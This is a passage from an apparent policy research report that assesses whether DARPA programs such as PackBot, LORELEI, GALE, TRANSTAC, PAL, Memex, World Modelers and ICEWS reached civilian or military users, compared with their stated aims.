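The armed forces were the first to use PackBots regularly. In the summer of 2002, about four years after the program started, US soldiers in Afghanistan sent them into caves to look for weapons and hidden fighters. That is very fast for a DARPA program. In Iraq, bomb disposal teams used PackBots to inspect and destroy roadside bombs from a safe distance, which became the robot's main use. The company delivered several thousand, most of them to the US military.

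Civilians then adopted the PackBot. Many police bomb squads bought it, since their task is nearly the same as that of military squads. Two PackBots were also the first robots to enter the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima, about five weeks after the tsunami of March 2011. They opened doors, filmed the interior and measured radiation in places where a worker could have stayed only briefly. They arrived too late to limit the accident, but the plant's operator kept using them for surveys, which is more than any robot from the DARPA Robotics Challenge has done.

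PackBot reached both military and civilian users because their work is so similar. A soldier at a cave, a police officer with a suspicious bag and an engineer in a reactor building all needed to look into a dangerous place through a robot's camera, and the same robot suited all three.

iRobot is better known for the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that it introduced in 2002. Some accounts credit military research for this too, but the Roomba shares a company with PackBot and not much else, so it does not affect the coding. iRobot sold its military business in 2016, and PackBot now belongs to Teledyne FLIR, a maker of sensors and defense equipment.

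### Coding the three lines

Four programs or groups of programs belong in the military row.

| Program | Civilian use | Military use | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless contests, 2004–2007 | Yes: robot taxis | None documented | Weak: people, and one sensor in the early cars |
| RACER, from 2021 | Yes, with low confidence: Field AI's customers | None yet; first deliveries due in 2027 | Weak for Field AI, strong for Overland AI |
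| BigDog and LS3 | Yes: industry, nuclear sites, police | Trials; regular use not established | Medium: new machine from the same company |
| Tactical Mobile Robotics | Yes: bomb squads, Fukushima | Yes: Afghanistan and Iraq | Strong: PackBot itself |

The entry for military use of technology from the driverless contests is the most doubtful. Velodyne sold its lidars widely, and some may well be on military vehicles in regular service. The contests also trained hundreds of engineers, some of whom went to defense companies. If the engineers who moved to Waymo are enough to connect it with the contests, then engineers who moved to defense companies should be enough to connect a military robot with them, and a thorough search might find one.

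Someone classifying these cases strictly could reject every link that depends only on people. The driverless contests and RACER would then have no civilian users, and Field AI would no longer count for the Subterranean Challenge. Spot would remain doubtful, and PackBot would be the only machine here clearly used by both the military and civilians.

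## Did language programs justified by disaster relief serve relief?

Software can spread more easily than robots because copying it costs almost nothing, so a language program with a civilian aim should have had a better chance of reaching relief workers than the robots of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA started such a program, Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents (LORELEI), in 2014, but no relief agency is known to use its systems. Three DARPA programs from the previous decade, all with openly military aims, led to software that civilians have used, including Apple's Siri.

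### What DARPA said LORELEI was for

A low-resource language has too little translated text or transcribed speech to train software in the usual way, though it may have millions of speakers. DARPA (2014) announced the call for proposals on October 30, 2014. In the notice, it asked for "rapid response human language technology" but named no beneficiaries.

DARPA stated the aim on the program's web page, *LORELEI*, which counts as a launch document because DARPA wrote it before a meeting for applicants that November. DARPA planned to use the technology for missions such as disaster relief, peacekeeping and the response to infectious diseases. The page's wording would also cover a coup or a border war, because DARPA expected the technology to apply to "any incident in which a sudden need emerges for assimilation of information" by the US government about a region where people use such languages.

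The aim is best classified as a shared mission. The information was for US government bodies, and people in a disaster would benefit only if those bodies acted on it. DARPA did not name relief agencies as users.

A year later, DARPA's *LORELEI Imagines Rapid Automated Language Toolkit* (2015) announced contracts with 13 organizations and gave the military need more prominence, stating that US forces often encounter languages for which translators are rare and no software exists. The list of missions stayed the same. DARPA later added "terrorist attack response" in budget requests to Congress, such as *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), but this was too late to affect the coding.

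Slator, a news site for the translation industry, found seven of the 13 contracts in a federal archive and put their total at nearly $26 million. The budget for fiscal years 2017 to 2020 came to about $58 million, according to the 2018 request and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). Spending fell from $25.6 million in fiscal 2017 to a planned $4 million in fiscal 2020.

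### How a surprise language test worked

Before LORELEI, building software for one language could take several years and tens of millions of dollars, mostly to pay people to translate and label examples. DARPA considered it impossible to cover the world's more than 7,000 languages this way. It wanted methods that could produce useful results within 24 hours of a new need. It also decided not to make full translation the main goal, because analysts would still have had far too much to read.

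The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that sets measurement standards, tested the teams every year from 2016 to 2019. The teams did not know beforehand which language they would work on. NIST sent them encrypted data and released the keys in stages, so nobody could start early. Each data set concerned a real past incident, such as a flood or an earthquake. Teams got some text in the language, a few grammars or dictionaries, and limited time with a native speaker. They then had to process new documents and submit the results by fixed deadlines.

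The main tests covered three tasks. Systems had to translate documents into English. They also had to find the names of people, places and organizations and, from 2017, match each name to a database entry, so that two spellings of a town would count as the same place. Finally, they had to fill in "situation frames", short records of what kind of need or problem a document described, where it was and how urgent it was. For example, if someone wrote that a village's well was full of mud, the system was supposed to record a need for water in that village.

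Eight of the 11 frame types were relief needs, such as food, shelter and medical help. The other three covered unrest and crime, terrorism, and political upheaval. The relief aim therefore shaped most of what the teams had to build, as it had in the Robotics Challenge, but the list also suited an analyst with no interest in relief.

Dawson's *An Extra Challenge in a Crisis* describes how ten researchers and students at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute worked on Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages spoken in Ethiopia. One of their tools rewrote any script in Latin letters, which makes names and borrowed words easier to recognize, and another highlighted names. The team also drew on better-known languages with similar words and spoke to a native speaker for an hour on Skype. Kevin Knight, who led the team, wanted to pick out the messages asking for food and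 water, so that an aid organization would know what to load on its trucks.

Speech was harder because the teams had almost no transcribed recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Topic Identification for Almost-Zero-Resource Languages* (2018) used a set of speech sounds meant to cover all languages and borrowed pronunciation models from related languages. It then trained classifiers to recognize types of situation without depending on any one language.

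| Year | Surprise languages | Deadlines after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Uyghur | One day, one week, one month |
| 2017 | Oromo, Tigrinya | One day, one week, one month |
| 2018 | Kinyarwanda, Sinhala | One day, one week |
| 2019 | Odia, Ilocano | One day, one week |

The program's own retrospective, by Tzoukermann, Christianson and colleagues (2021) in *Advances in Low-Resource and Endangered Languages*, gives the deadlines, which were meant to match the stages at which relief planners need information. Dawson describes the 2017 test as a three-week assignment, so the "month" could be shorter in practice.

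In 2016, one team scored about 60 out of 100 for finding names in Uyghur, with the help of a model trained on Uzbek, a related language. By 2019, according to Tzoukermann and colleagues, the systems found names in Odia and Ilocano almost as well as in English. On situation frames, they did 85 percent as well.

These results show progress on names. The figure for situation frames is harder to interpret because it is relative to performance in English, and a system that did badly in English could still do 85 percent as well in Odia. The people who prepared the correct answers also often disagreed about them. The retrospective, whose four authors included LORELEI's program manager and a DARPA contractor, gives the percentage without the underlying scores.

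### Three exercises in the Balkans

LORELEI came closest to its stated aim in three disaster exercises, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Montenegro. Its software fed information into the Next-Generation Incident Command System (NICS), a shared online map that emergency services use to coordinate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory had developed NICS with the US Department of Homeland Security, and NATO was paying to adapt it for the region.

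The Bosnian exercise, in September 2017, brought together almost 1,300 emergency workers from 34 countries. The organizers could not use real social media in case people mistook the exercise for a real disaster, so journalism students posted about 2,000 messages to a closed network, posing as victims, reporters or bystanders. About half of the messages were in English. LORELEI sorted the messages by need, urgency, place and time, and commanders could see the results on a map.

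NATO (2019) reported that 250 emergency workers and experts practiced for wildfires in Montenegro in the fall of 2019. LORELEI's researchers had to add wildfires as a new type of situation and did so within 24 hours. Of the 811 simulated messages, 332 described a need and 479 were irrelevant.

Tzoukermann and colleagues report that the system detected 72 percent of the needs and that 60.2 percent of its alerts were about real needs. It identified the right type of need in 70.5 percent of the cases it detected. If each message had described one need, the system would have found about 239 of the 332 needs, missed 93, and sent about 158 false alerts. It would have found and correctly labeled only about half of the needs.

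The researchers considered anything above 50 percent good enough to try in real emergencies, but gave no reason for this threshold. A dispatcher who could check each alert in a few seconds might well accept 158 false ones, but they would be disastrous if each sent out a fire engine. The researchers also wrote that the organizers could identify every disaster situation that people had reported. This could still be true despite the missed messages if several people reported the same fire.

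The exercise also avoided the problem DARPA created LORELEI to solve. Montenegrin is so close to Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian that software for those languages can mostly handle it. A language like Tigrinya would have been much harder. Firefighters and other civilian responders took part in the exercises, but these were trials with simulated messages, so they do not count as deployment.

### Who used LORELEI afterwards?

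Tzoukermann and colleagues wrote their retrospective as the program was ending and named no organization that used LORELEI in its regular work, though they expected the systems to be useful in real operations. NICS was already in use in several countries, but nothing indicates that any of them kept the LORELEI component. NATO credited NICS with the success in Montenegro and did not mention LORELEI.

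As with the contest robots, this silence is stronger evidence about civilian users than about military commands and intelligence agencies. In its 2019 budget request, DARPA planned to demonstrate LORELEI on "languages of interest to potential transition sponsors", but did not name the sponsors or the languages. The 2021 retrospective lists an address at Fort Meade, Maryland, for the program manager, Boyan Onyshkevych. The National Security Agency has its headquarters there, but other defense organizations are there too, and the address does not prove that any of them uses the software.

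Some of the researchers later worked for the intelligence agencies' research office, IARPA. Its program *Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in Any Language (MATERIAL)* funded tools that let an analyst search speech and text in low-resource languages by typing a question in English. All four of its main contractors, Johns Hopkins, Columbia, Raytheon BBN and the Information Sciences Institute, had also held LORELEI contracts. The team described by Mortensen, Neubig and colleagues (2019) included Leidos, a large defense and intelligence contractor. These people and companies closely connect LORELEI to intelligence users, but the connections consist of further research and do not establish that the technology was deployed.

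The program's best-documented legacy is its data. LORELEI paid for dictionaries, translations and labeled text in about 30 languages, and the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania is still publishing them. *LORELEI Uyghur Incident Language Pack* (Tracey, Graff and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 28 million words of Uyghur text. In June 2026 the consortium released *LORELEI Multiway Translated Text*, which contains English texts with translations into 24 languages. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024), a survey of language technology, lists LORELEI's Oromo, Somali and Swahili data among the resources for Kenyan researchers.

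*Overview of the DARPA LORELEI Program* (Christianson, Duncan and Onyshkevych, 2018) reports that DARPA and NIST also opened the annual tests to teams outside the program to encourage research on the problem. At least one tool spread widely. The Information Sciences Institute's Uroman, which converts any script to Latin letters, is free to download, and Meta's researchers used it to build speech software for more than 1,100 languages.

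This helped civilian research, but the coding rules require regular use, and research on new language tools does not qualify. If it did, GALE would get the same credit, because researchers around the world have used its data too.

Relief workers also need LORELEI's systems less than they did in 2014. Google Translate has covered all seven surprise languages since 2022, and it already covered Sinhala when NIST chose that language for the 2018 test. A free service on a phone is easier to use than a prototype that needs a research team. Google Translate does not sort thousands of messages by need, but general-purpose AI models can now do that in many languages.

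### GALE and foreign television

DARPA's Global Autonomous Language Exploitation program (GALE) ran from 2005 to about 2011, when the US was fighting in Iraq and had too few Arabic linguists. Its stated aim was military. DARPA wanted software that could extract the important facts from huge amounts of Arabic and Chinese speech and text and give them to commanders and analysts in English.

Three teams, led by BBN Technologies, IBM and SRI International, built systems that transcribed broadcasts, translated the text into English, and then pulled out passages that answered a user's question. To score a translation, an editor made the fewest changes needed to give it the same meaning as a human translation. The fewer words the editor had to change, the better the score.

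GALE contributed to systems that the armed forces were already using. BBN's Broadcast Monitoring System recorded foreign television around the clock and produced a searchable transcript with an English translation within minutes. US military commands used it to follow Arabic news channels. BBN had built the first version under earlier DARPA programs, and GALE improved it.

Civilians benefited through Moses, a free translation program that university researchers released in 2007. The European Union paid for most of the work on Moses, and DARPA's GALE program was one of several American funders. The European Commission used Moses to run a translation service for its own staff from 2013 until 2017, when it switched to newer methods. Moses would almost certainly have existed without DARPA's funding.

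### TRANSTAC and talking to Iraqis

The TRANSTAC program, which ran from about 2006 to 2010, was for soldiers who had to talk to local people without an interpreter. The soldier spoke English into a laptop or handheld device. The device turned the speech into text, translated it and read the translation aloud in Iraqi Arabic. It translated the reply into English the same way. Later versions handled Dari and Pashto, the main languages of Afghanistan.

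NIST also tested these systems. American soldiers and marines used them to talk with native speakers in scenes such as a vehicle checkpoint, a medical examination or a meeting with a village leader. Bilingual judges then checked how much of the meaning the systems had conveyed. By 2010 the systems it tested ran on smartphones.

The armed forces tried the devices in Iraq. In 2006 US Joint Forces Command bought a few dozen each of IBM's MASTOR and SRI's IraqComm systems for troops to evaluate. In 2007 IBM offered the government 10,000 free copies of its software and 1,000 devices to run it. How often soldiers used these systems is not well documented. Troops had used another translator, the Phraselator, since the early years of the war in Afghanistan, but it only played recorded phrases and did not come from TRANSTAC. The Army later bought translation apps for Iraqi Arabic and Pashto, which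 may contain some of TRANSTAC's technology. The safest coding for military use is therefore "trials", even though the whole program was designed for soldiers.

Carnegie Mellon University worked on TRANSTAC. In 2009 Alex Waibel, a professor there, launched Jibbigo, a speech translator for phones that worked without an internet connection. Travelers could buy it in several languages, and it had a version for Iraqi Arabic. Facebook bought Waibel's company in 2013 and later withdrew the app. Waibel had been working on speech translation since around 1990, partly with civilian funding, so Jibbigo was only partly a product of TRANSTAC.

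An older military project at Carnegie Mellon helped in a real disaster. In the 1990s, defense money paid for work there on portable speech translators, including one for Haitian Creole, while US troops were serving in Haiti. After the earthquake of January 2010, the university released its Creole data to the public. Microsoft used it, along with other sources, to put a Creole translator online in less than five days. Volunteers who spoke Creole still did most of the urgent work, translating tens of thousands of text messages from Haitians asking for help.

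Tzoukermann and colleagues cite the Haitian earthquake as an example of the problem LORELEI was meant to solve. The Creole project is not among the coded cases, because people remember it mainly for its usefulness. But it contributed more clearly to relief than anything documented for LORELEI.

### PAL, Siri and the Army's command posts

DARPA began the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) program in 2003 to develop software that would learn from its users and take over routine work, so that military commanders could manage with smaller staffs. SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, received an initial $22 million for the larger of PAL's two projects, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes (CALO). CALO's name comes from a Latin word for a soldier's servant. Carnegie Mellon received $7 million for the other project, RADAR. Press accounts usually put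 PAL's cost at about $150 million over five years.

About 300 researchers from more than 20 organizations worked on CALO, and they tested it mostly on office work, such as sorting email, scheduling meetings and preparing documents. Companies and military headquarters do these tasks in much the same way, so a civilian market was easy to imagine from the beginning.

SRI set up a company called Siri in December 2007, while CALO was still running. Adam Cheyer, one of the founders, had been a leading engineer on CALO. In February 2010 Siri released an iPhone app that could book a table or find a taxi when asked aloud. Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. Hundreds of millions of people have used it since.

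The connection between CALO and Siri is real but often exaggerated. CALO was meant to learn a user's habits over months, while the first Siri mostly matched requests to online services. Siri's founders wrote much of the product from scratch and drew on other research at SRI, and the early app used speech recognition from another company, Nuance. Siri is best described as a new product from the same institute, the middle grade of lineage.

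PAL's link to the armed forces is stronger. The Army used Command Post of the Future, which let officers in different places work on the same maps and plans and which, like PAL, began as a DARPA program. SRI's researchers added a PAL feature that learned a procedure from an officer's demonstration. For example, an officer could turn one incident report into a map symbol and a line in a briefing, and the software could then repeat the steps for each new report. SRI's researchers reported that soldiers had used the feature in their regular work since the summer of 2010.

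PAL therefore reached both the armed forces and civilians within eight years, through a modest military feature built from the program's own software and a famous civilian product less closely connected to the program.

### Coding the four programs

| Program | Stated aim | Civilian use | Military use | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORELEI, from 2014 | Shared mission | None documented | None documented | Exercises and research data only |
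| GALE, from 2005 | Military | Yes: European Commission | Yes: monitoring of foreign television | Medium: partly funded code, and an improved older product |
| TRANSTAC, from about 2006 | Military | Yes, with low confidence: Jibbigo | Trials; regular use not established | Weak: people from the same university |
| PAL, from 2003 | Military | Yes: Siri | Yes: Army command system | Medium for Siri, strong for the Army |

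LORELEI is the only one of the four programs with a stated civilian aim, but it served civilians no more than the three military programs did. It is the only one without a documented civilian user, and none of the four is known to have become a regular tool of disaster relief.

The other three had all reached civilians within twelve years of starting. LORELEI began twelve years ago, so its age does not explain the difference.

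The choice of comparisons explains more of it, since PAL is well known because of Siri. Even within PAL, Carnegie Mellon's RADAR has no comparable product. A strict coder could also reject Jibbigo, because its link to TRANSTAC is mostly through people, and Moses, because Europe paid for most of it, which would leave Siri as the only civilian product.

The entry for LORELEI's military use is the most likely to change. LORELEI produced tools that suit an analyst at least as well as a relief worker, as did Memex, the DARPA search program that began in the same year.

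## What happened to search and forecasting tools justified by trafficking and hunger?

DARPA's search program Memex reached its intended users, including prosecutors in New York, who used its tools in hundreds of human trafficking investigations. But DARPA had named other users from the start, and police soon saw uses for the tools against other crimes. Less is documented about how World Modelers, a later program that focused first on food shortages, was used. This section compares it with the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which DARPA built to warn military commanders of political crises.

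### What DARPA promised

In its notice of February 4, 2014, DARPA (2014) asked for research to "maintain technological superiority" in web search and did not mention trafficking. Five days later, DARPA's press release *Memex Aims to Create a New Paradigm for Domain-Specific Search* (2014) announced that the program would first address human trafficking, "a key Defense Department mission". DARPA reasoned that trafficking plays a part in many military, police and intelligence investigations, and that traffickers advertise online. DARPA also promised better search for military, government and commercial users.

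DARPA's aim of helping prosecutors catch traffickers is better coded as a shared mission than as a benefit for civilians alone, because DARPA also named military users in the release and described fighting trafficking as a defense mission.

A year later, DARPA told Congress that it expected to use Memex against trafficking, terrorism, drugs and money laundering, and to search "large intelligence repositories" as well as the internet. This statement came too late to affect the coding, but it fits the broad wording of the launch. According to OODA Loop's *The Man Who Lit the Dark Web* (2016), the tools could in theory have served many purposes, and DARPA needed to show that they worked for at least one.

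But trafficking was more than a convenient example, because investigators wanted such a tool before DARPA had paid anyone to build it. The FBI invited DARPA to join a task force on sex trafficking before the Super Bowl of February 2014, according to Defense Media Network's *DARPA Ushers Game-changing Technology into the Real World*. Pellerin (2017), in *DARPA Program Helps to Fight Human Trafficking*, reported that DARPA's researchers had also been working with the Manhattan district attorney before the program formally began.

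### How the tools connect advertisements

Ordinary search engines rank pages largely by popularity. They tend to miss pages that few others link to or that disappear within days, as many advertisements for sex do. Memex's tools dealt with this in three steps.

The first step is crawling, in which a program repeatedly visits chosen sites and saves advertisements before they disappear. Researchers at New York University worked on "focused crawlers", which look for pages about one subject, according to NYU School of Engineering's *DARPA Contract to Fund Exploration of Hard-to-Find Information on the Web*. The University of Southern California's system, Domain-specific Insight Graphs (DIG), indexed more than 150 million US sex advertisements in three years, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *The Human Trafficking Project*.

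The software then has to extract the useful details. USC Viterbi's *What's Going On* (2017) describes DIG's task as finding names and phone numbers in millions of pages, all in different formats. Some traffickers made this harder on purpose by putting contact details on signs that young women held up in photographs, where a text search would not find them.

Finally, the software links advertisements that share a detail. If one phone number appears in advertisements for several women, a single organization may be selling them. Tattoos and repeated phrases can also link advertisements. Carnegie Mellon researchers also studied how to recognize the same hotel room furniture in different pictures, according to Scientific American's *Human Traffickers Caught on Hidden Internet* (2015).

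Suppose an advertisement in Newark and another in Boston list the same phone number, and the photograph from the Boston advertisement also appears in a third one with a different number. The software would group all three and put them on a map with their dates. An investigator who started with one phone number would have two, and a possible route between cities.

Such links are leads, not proof, because two independent sex workers may share a phone. Wade Shen, who managed Memex after its first manager, Chris White, told Pellerin that phrases such as "new in town" hint at trafficking. Those phrases would also fit someone who travels for work by choice.

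White limited what the tools could collect. They did not search password-protected pages, and DARPA ruled out proposals for identifying the servers behind anonymous services in its launch release. Less than two years after Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance programs, White told Scientific American that the team wanted to avoid "the specter of snooping and surveillance".

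### Use by prosecutors

The best-documented user of Memex is the Manhattan district attorney's office. In one early case, a woman climbed out of a sixth-floor window in November 2012 to escape men who had held and abused her for two days. She fell but survived. The prosecutor's office and the Defense Department confirmed to Scientific American that Memex had helped to convict one of the men, Benjamin Gaston, who was sentenced to 50 years to life. By early 2015 the tools had contributed to at least 20 active investigations.

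The district attorney, Vance (2018), told a House subcommittee that his office now used Memex in every trafficking case. He said that in 2017 it had screened more than 6,000 arrests with the tools and used them in 271 investigations and six new sex trafficking indictments. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop Memex, reports that the share of prostitution arrests the office screened for signs of trafficking rose from 5 to 62 percent, and that investigations that began with such arrests rose from 15 to 300 a year.

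These figures show that the software was used regularly, but they are weaker evidence of how much it helped. Vance's office announced its trafficking unit in 2014, the year Memex arrived, so new staff may explain part of the increase. The six indictments are only about 2 percent of the 271 investigations, although some investigations may have led to charges later or to charges for other crimes.

More than 33 agencies were using the Memex tools by January 2017, and more than 40, including some abroad, when the program ended in 2018. A San Francisco prosecutor called the software "invaluable" for linking traffickers to victims, according to *Memex Tool Invaluable To San Francisco District Attorney's Office*, a press release from IST Research, one of the program's contractors. DARPA gave police free access, so the number of agencies is weaker evidence that police found the tools useful than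 sales would be.

### Where the code and the research went

In April 2015 DARPA released much of the software as open source. infoDOCKET's *New Search Tech* (2015) counted 40 tools from 17 organizations, with licenses that varied by project. Later users are hard to trace because the code is public, as with the AI Cyber Challenge.

Traffic Jam, which a detective in California used to find a trafficker working across several states, began at Carnegie Mellon in 2011 without DARPA's help. Its developers spun it off into a company, Marinus Analytics, and DARPA later paid Carnegie Mellon $3.6 million to improve it, so Memex deserves some credit for later versions but not for the original. TellFinder, which the Manhattan office used to search and summarize sex advertisements, is more directly linked to Memex because Uncharted Software developed it as part of the program.

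Law enforcement officials told DARPA's team that they could also use Memex against gun and drug trafficking. FedScoop's *Memex* describes a demonstration that followed message board conversations about a person in Europe who claimed to sell illegal firearms.

After Memex, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained software to decide whether two accounts on different forums belong to the same person. The software compares usernames, writing and contacts, and can connect an anonymous account on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' addresses, to a public profile under a real name. The researchers said that 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The work broke no rule, because DARPA's limits on Memex ruled out identifying servers and internet addresses but did not cover identifying people through their writing, and the laboratory paid for the work from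 its own technology office. Still, it suggests that a program's limits do little to restrict what its researchers do afterward.

DARPA planned to transfer Memex software to "multiple national security and intelligence missions", according to its last budget entry for the program, in *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), but it named no recipient. The plan makes military or intelligence use quite likely, though it doesn't show that the software was deployed. According to its budget documents, DARPA spent about $81 million on Memex over five years, which would be a lot for a tool meant only for prosecutors.

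### Did Giant Oak's screening tool come from Memex?

Giant Oak, a small company in Arlington, Virginia, sold US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) a search tool called Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST). An analyst enters details such as a person's name, email address and citizenship. GOST searches social media and other sources, ranks what it finds from zero to 100, and learns from the analyst's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

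404 Media's *Inside ICE's Database for Finding 'Derogatory' Online Speech* drew on documents that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit. The documents describe a 2016 pilot in which ICE looked for people from "countries of concern" who might overstay their visas, and planned to follow their social media from the visa application through their stay in the United States. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU objected that the government should not use algorithms to decide "which of us is 'risky'". ICE has paid Giant Oak more than $10 million since 2017, and a Giant Oak contract with the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, ended in August 2022.

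Giant Oak worked on Memex. Defense One's *DARPA's New Search Engine Puts Google in the Dust* (2015) reported that the company's team was responsible for the program's social science. In a 2019 press release, Giant Oak described its tool GOST as "born out of DARPA's research and development programs", without naming any. Memex and GOST are also both designed to search one subject at a time. These links suggest but do not prove that software built to find trafficking victims was later used to screen immigrants.

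The dates make this doubtful.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Gary Shiffman founds Giant Oak |
| 2014 | The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, starts using GOST |
| August 2014 | Giant Oak's team starts work on Memex |
| 2016 | ICE's visa pilot |

GOST was in use within months of Giant Oak joining Memex, and possibly before it joined. The team's main job on Memex was to keep others from misreading the data, not to build a search engine. Nextgov's *Agencies Try a Tool That Digs Up What Google Doesn't* (2016) traces the company's origin to earlier DARPA work, in which Shiffman used big data to look for foreign fighters in Afghanistan. 404 Media identifies a DARPA program he worked on there as Nexus 7, whose purpose was openly military. White had also worked on data tools for the military in Afghanistan, starting in 2010, so a shared background could explain why GOST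 and Memex look alike.

GOST therefore probably did not originate in Memex, though Memex may have influenced later versions. A contract or technical document showing shared code would change this assessment. If GOST descends from any DARPA program, Nexus 7 is the more likely one, though the only link is the founder's experience. That link does not affect how this report classifies Memex.

### A kept promise and an exclusive one

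Even if GOST had come from Memex, immigration screening would not have contradicted DARPA's launch release. In it, DARPA wrote that Memex would "ultimately apply to any public domain content" and referred to government users in general. DARPA did not list immigration among the four missions in the 2015 budget document, but it called those missions "anticipated" and did not rule out others.

A researcher who joined to fight trafficking could still feel misled. Shen called Memex a "noble cause" and said many performers felt a need to use their technology for one. Screening might even make trafficking harder to fight, since some victims are immigrants who avoid the police for fear of deportation. But the branch of ICE that used GOST to look for visa violators also investigates trafficking, so a single agency could easily use one tool for both.

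DARPA kept its promise with Memex, since prosecutors used the tools against traffickers for years. But it never promised that this would be the only use, and it planned to give the software to intelligence agencies too. A prosecutor could therefore have relied on the launch release to judge whether a useful tool was coming, but an engineer who wanted to work only on trafficking could not have relied on it.

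Counting civilian and military users only partly answers the second question. ICE is a civilian agency, so under the coding rules its use of a Memex tool would have counted as civilian, just like a prosecutor's. Coding a program as civilian will therefore do little to reassure people who object to mass screening.

### World Modelers and food shortages

World Modelers combined written reports with numerical models to explain how a crisis develops. Software might find in one report that fighting has closed a road, and in another that traders use that road to bring grain to a town. Researchers wanted to connect such statements to models of harvests, prices and transport so that an analyst could ask what would happen if the rains also failed. According to its *World Modelers* page, DARPA aimed to link dozens of models and get answers within weeks or even hours, where existing methods took months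 or years. The forecasts would be for one to five years ahead.

DARPA described the program's subject as "national security questions" and chose food insecurity as the first use. It hoped the program could produce recommendations in time to avert a crisis. Aid agencies and military staffs both try to anticipate famines and the conflicts that may follow, so the aim counts as a shared mission. This coding is provisional because DARPA's page has no date, though its wording suggests DARPA wrote it early in the program.

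The funded organizations emphasized different aims. Pitt's Swanson School of Engineering (2018) described its project as one of eight that would focus mainly on problems like famine in South Sudan. In *SAUCE and Security*, Charles River Analytics announced a contract worth over $4.4 million to help analysts model "national and global security threats". In *Computational modeling may soon help researchers predict, and prevent, food insecurity* (2018), a researcher on a $13 million project led by the University of Southern California pointed out that food insecurity often leads to conflict and so matters for defense.

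DARPA also had an openly military program on similar methods, Causal Exploration of Complex Operational Environments, which built causal models to help command staffs plan missions. DARPA planned to spend $25.6 million on it in fiscal 2018. The agency could fund such modeling without mentioning hunger, so it did not need the food aim as a cover.

The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit, built 13 models for East Africa. Some fed into others, so a forecast of crop yields could help predict malnutrition. AIR's *DARPA World Modelers* reports that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was using several of the models to monitor food security, and that the Gates Foundation had continued to develop the program's open-source infrastructure. *Linking agriculture household and transport modelling for national Food Security*, from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO,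 describes another model from the program. It covers farming, household food and transport, and was first built for the Horn of Africa. CSIRO now offers it for use elsewhere.

AIR's account is the only evidence of regular use, and AIR has an interest in its models' success. The use has probably ended, because the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID later that year. The freeze temporarily suspended even FEWS NET, the main US famine warning service, according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *How a DSI Scholars Team Leveraged AI to Address Real-World Food Insecurity*.

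No published evaluation compares World Modelers' forecasts with the food shortages that followed, so it is also unclear how well the models worked. USAID may have found them useful without knowing how accurate they were.

### ICEWS and political crises

ICEWS had a military aim, not a humanitarian one. When DARPA awarded Lockheed Martin a $1.3 million contract for the first phase, the company announced that the system would let military commanders "anticipate and respond to worldwide political crises" (Lockheed Martin, 2007). The target accuracy was more than 80 percent.

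The software converts each news story into a record of who did what to whom, when and where. It scores each event by how hostile or cooperative it was. Statistical models then use patterns that came before earlier crises to forecast five kinds of trouble, such as rebellions and ethnic or religious violence, up to six months ahead. To forecast a possible rebellion in Indonesia, for example, the system combines separate forecasts from five models, giving some more weight than others.

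Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* says the forecasts are more than 80 percent accurate in one place and more than 90 percent in another. Neither figure means much by itself because crises are rare. If rebellions broke out in 8 of the 167 countries covered, someone who always predicted peace would be right for 159 of them, or 95 percent. The developers also point to Paraguay, where analysts using ICEWS warned of a political crisis three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. That success is hard to judge without knowing how many false alarms there were.

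The armed forces adopted ICEWS, whatever its accuracy. The Office of Naval Research awarded a contract for a worldwide version in February 2012, according to its notice *Worldwide Integrated Crisis of Early Warning System (W-ICEWS)* (2012). AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* reports that ICEWS became a program of record, meaning it had its own lasting place in the defense budget. A classified version is part of a US military planning network. Wikipedia's *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System* mentions the US Southern and Pacific Commands only as testers.

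Lockheed Martin also put the event data on Harvard's public research archive, where political scientists can use them to study conflict. This is a civilian benefit that nobody had promised, but like LORELEI's language data, it does not count as deployment. A Lockheed manager told AFCEA that the tool also helped the Foreign Service, the US diplomatic corps, but gave no details. The manager suggested insurance and real estate as possible markets.

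### Coding the three programs

| Program | Stated aim | Civilian use | Military use | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memex, from 2014 | Shared mission | Yes: prosecutors and police | None documented | Strong: the program's own tools |
| World Modelers, from about 2018 | Shared mission | Yes, with low confidence: USAID | None documented | Strong, on AIR's word |
| ICEWS, from 2007 | Military | Not established | Yes: crisis forecasting and planning | Strong: the system itself |

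The stated aims predicted use better here than they did for rescue robots or relief languages. Memex and World Modelers, which had civilian aims, and ICEWS, which had a military one, all reached the kind of user DARPA had described. The aims look less informative about whether each tool stayed with those users. Police considered using Memex for gun and drug cases, and ICEWS data went to universities. Too little is known about World Modelers to tell.

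The entry for Memex's military use is the least certain, because intelligence agencies count as military users under the rules and DARPA spent the program's last year preparing the software for them. One confirmed military user would change the entry to "both", but the promise about trafficking would still have been kept.

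## What do large samples of papers, patents and contracts show?

Most of the programs compared so far are well known, so they are not a fair sample. Four quantitative studies cover thousands of papers, patents or firms, so their results depend much less on which cases someone chose. None of them records what funders said a program was for, so they can't directly test whether a stated civilian aim predicts use. They do show that research spreads well beyond its original task, and that commercial development and military use often go together.

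### What a patent citation measures

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly on an invention in return for describing it publicly. Patents usually cite earlier patents and papers on related work, so researchers can start from a paper and find the patents that cited it years later. These public, dated records cover whole fields, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memories of which projects succeeded.

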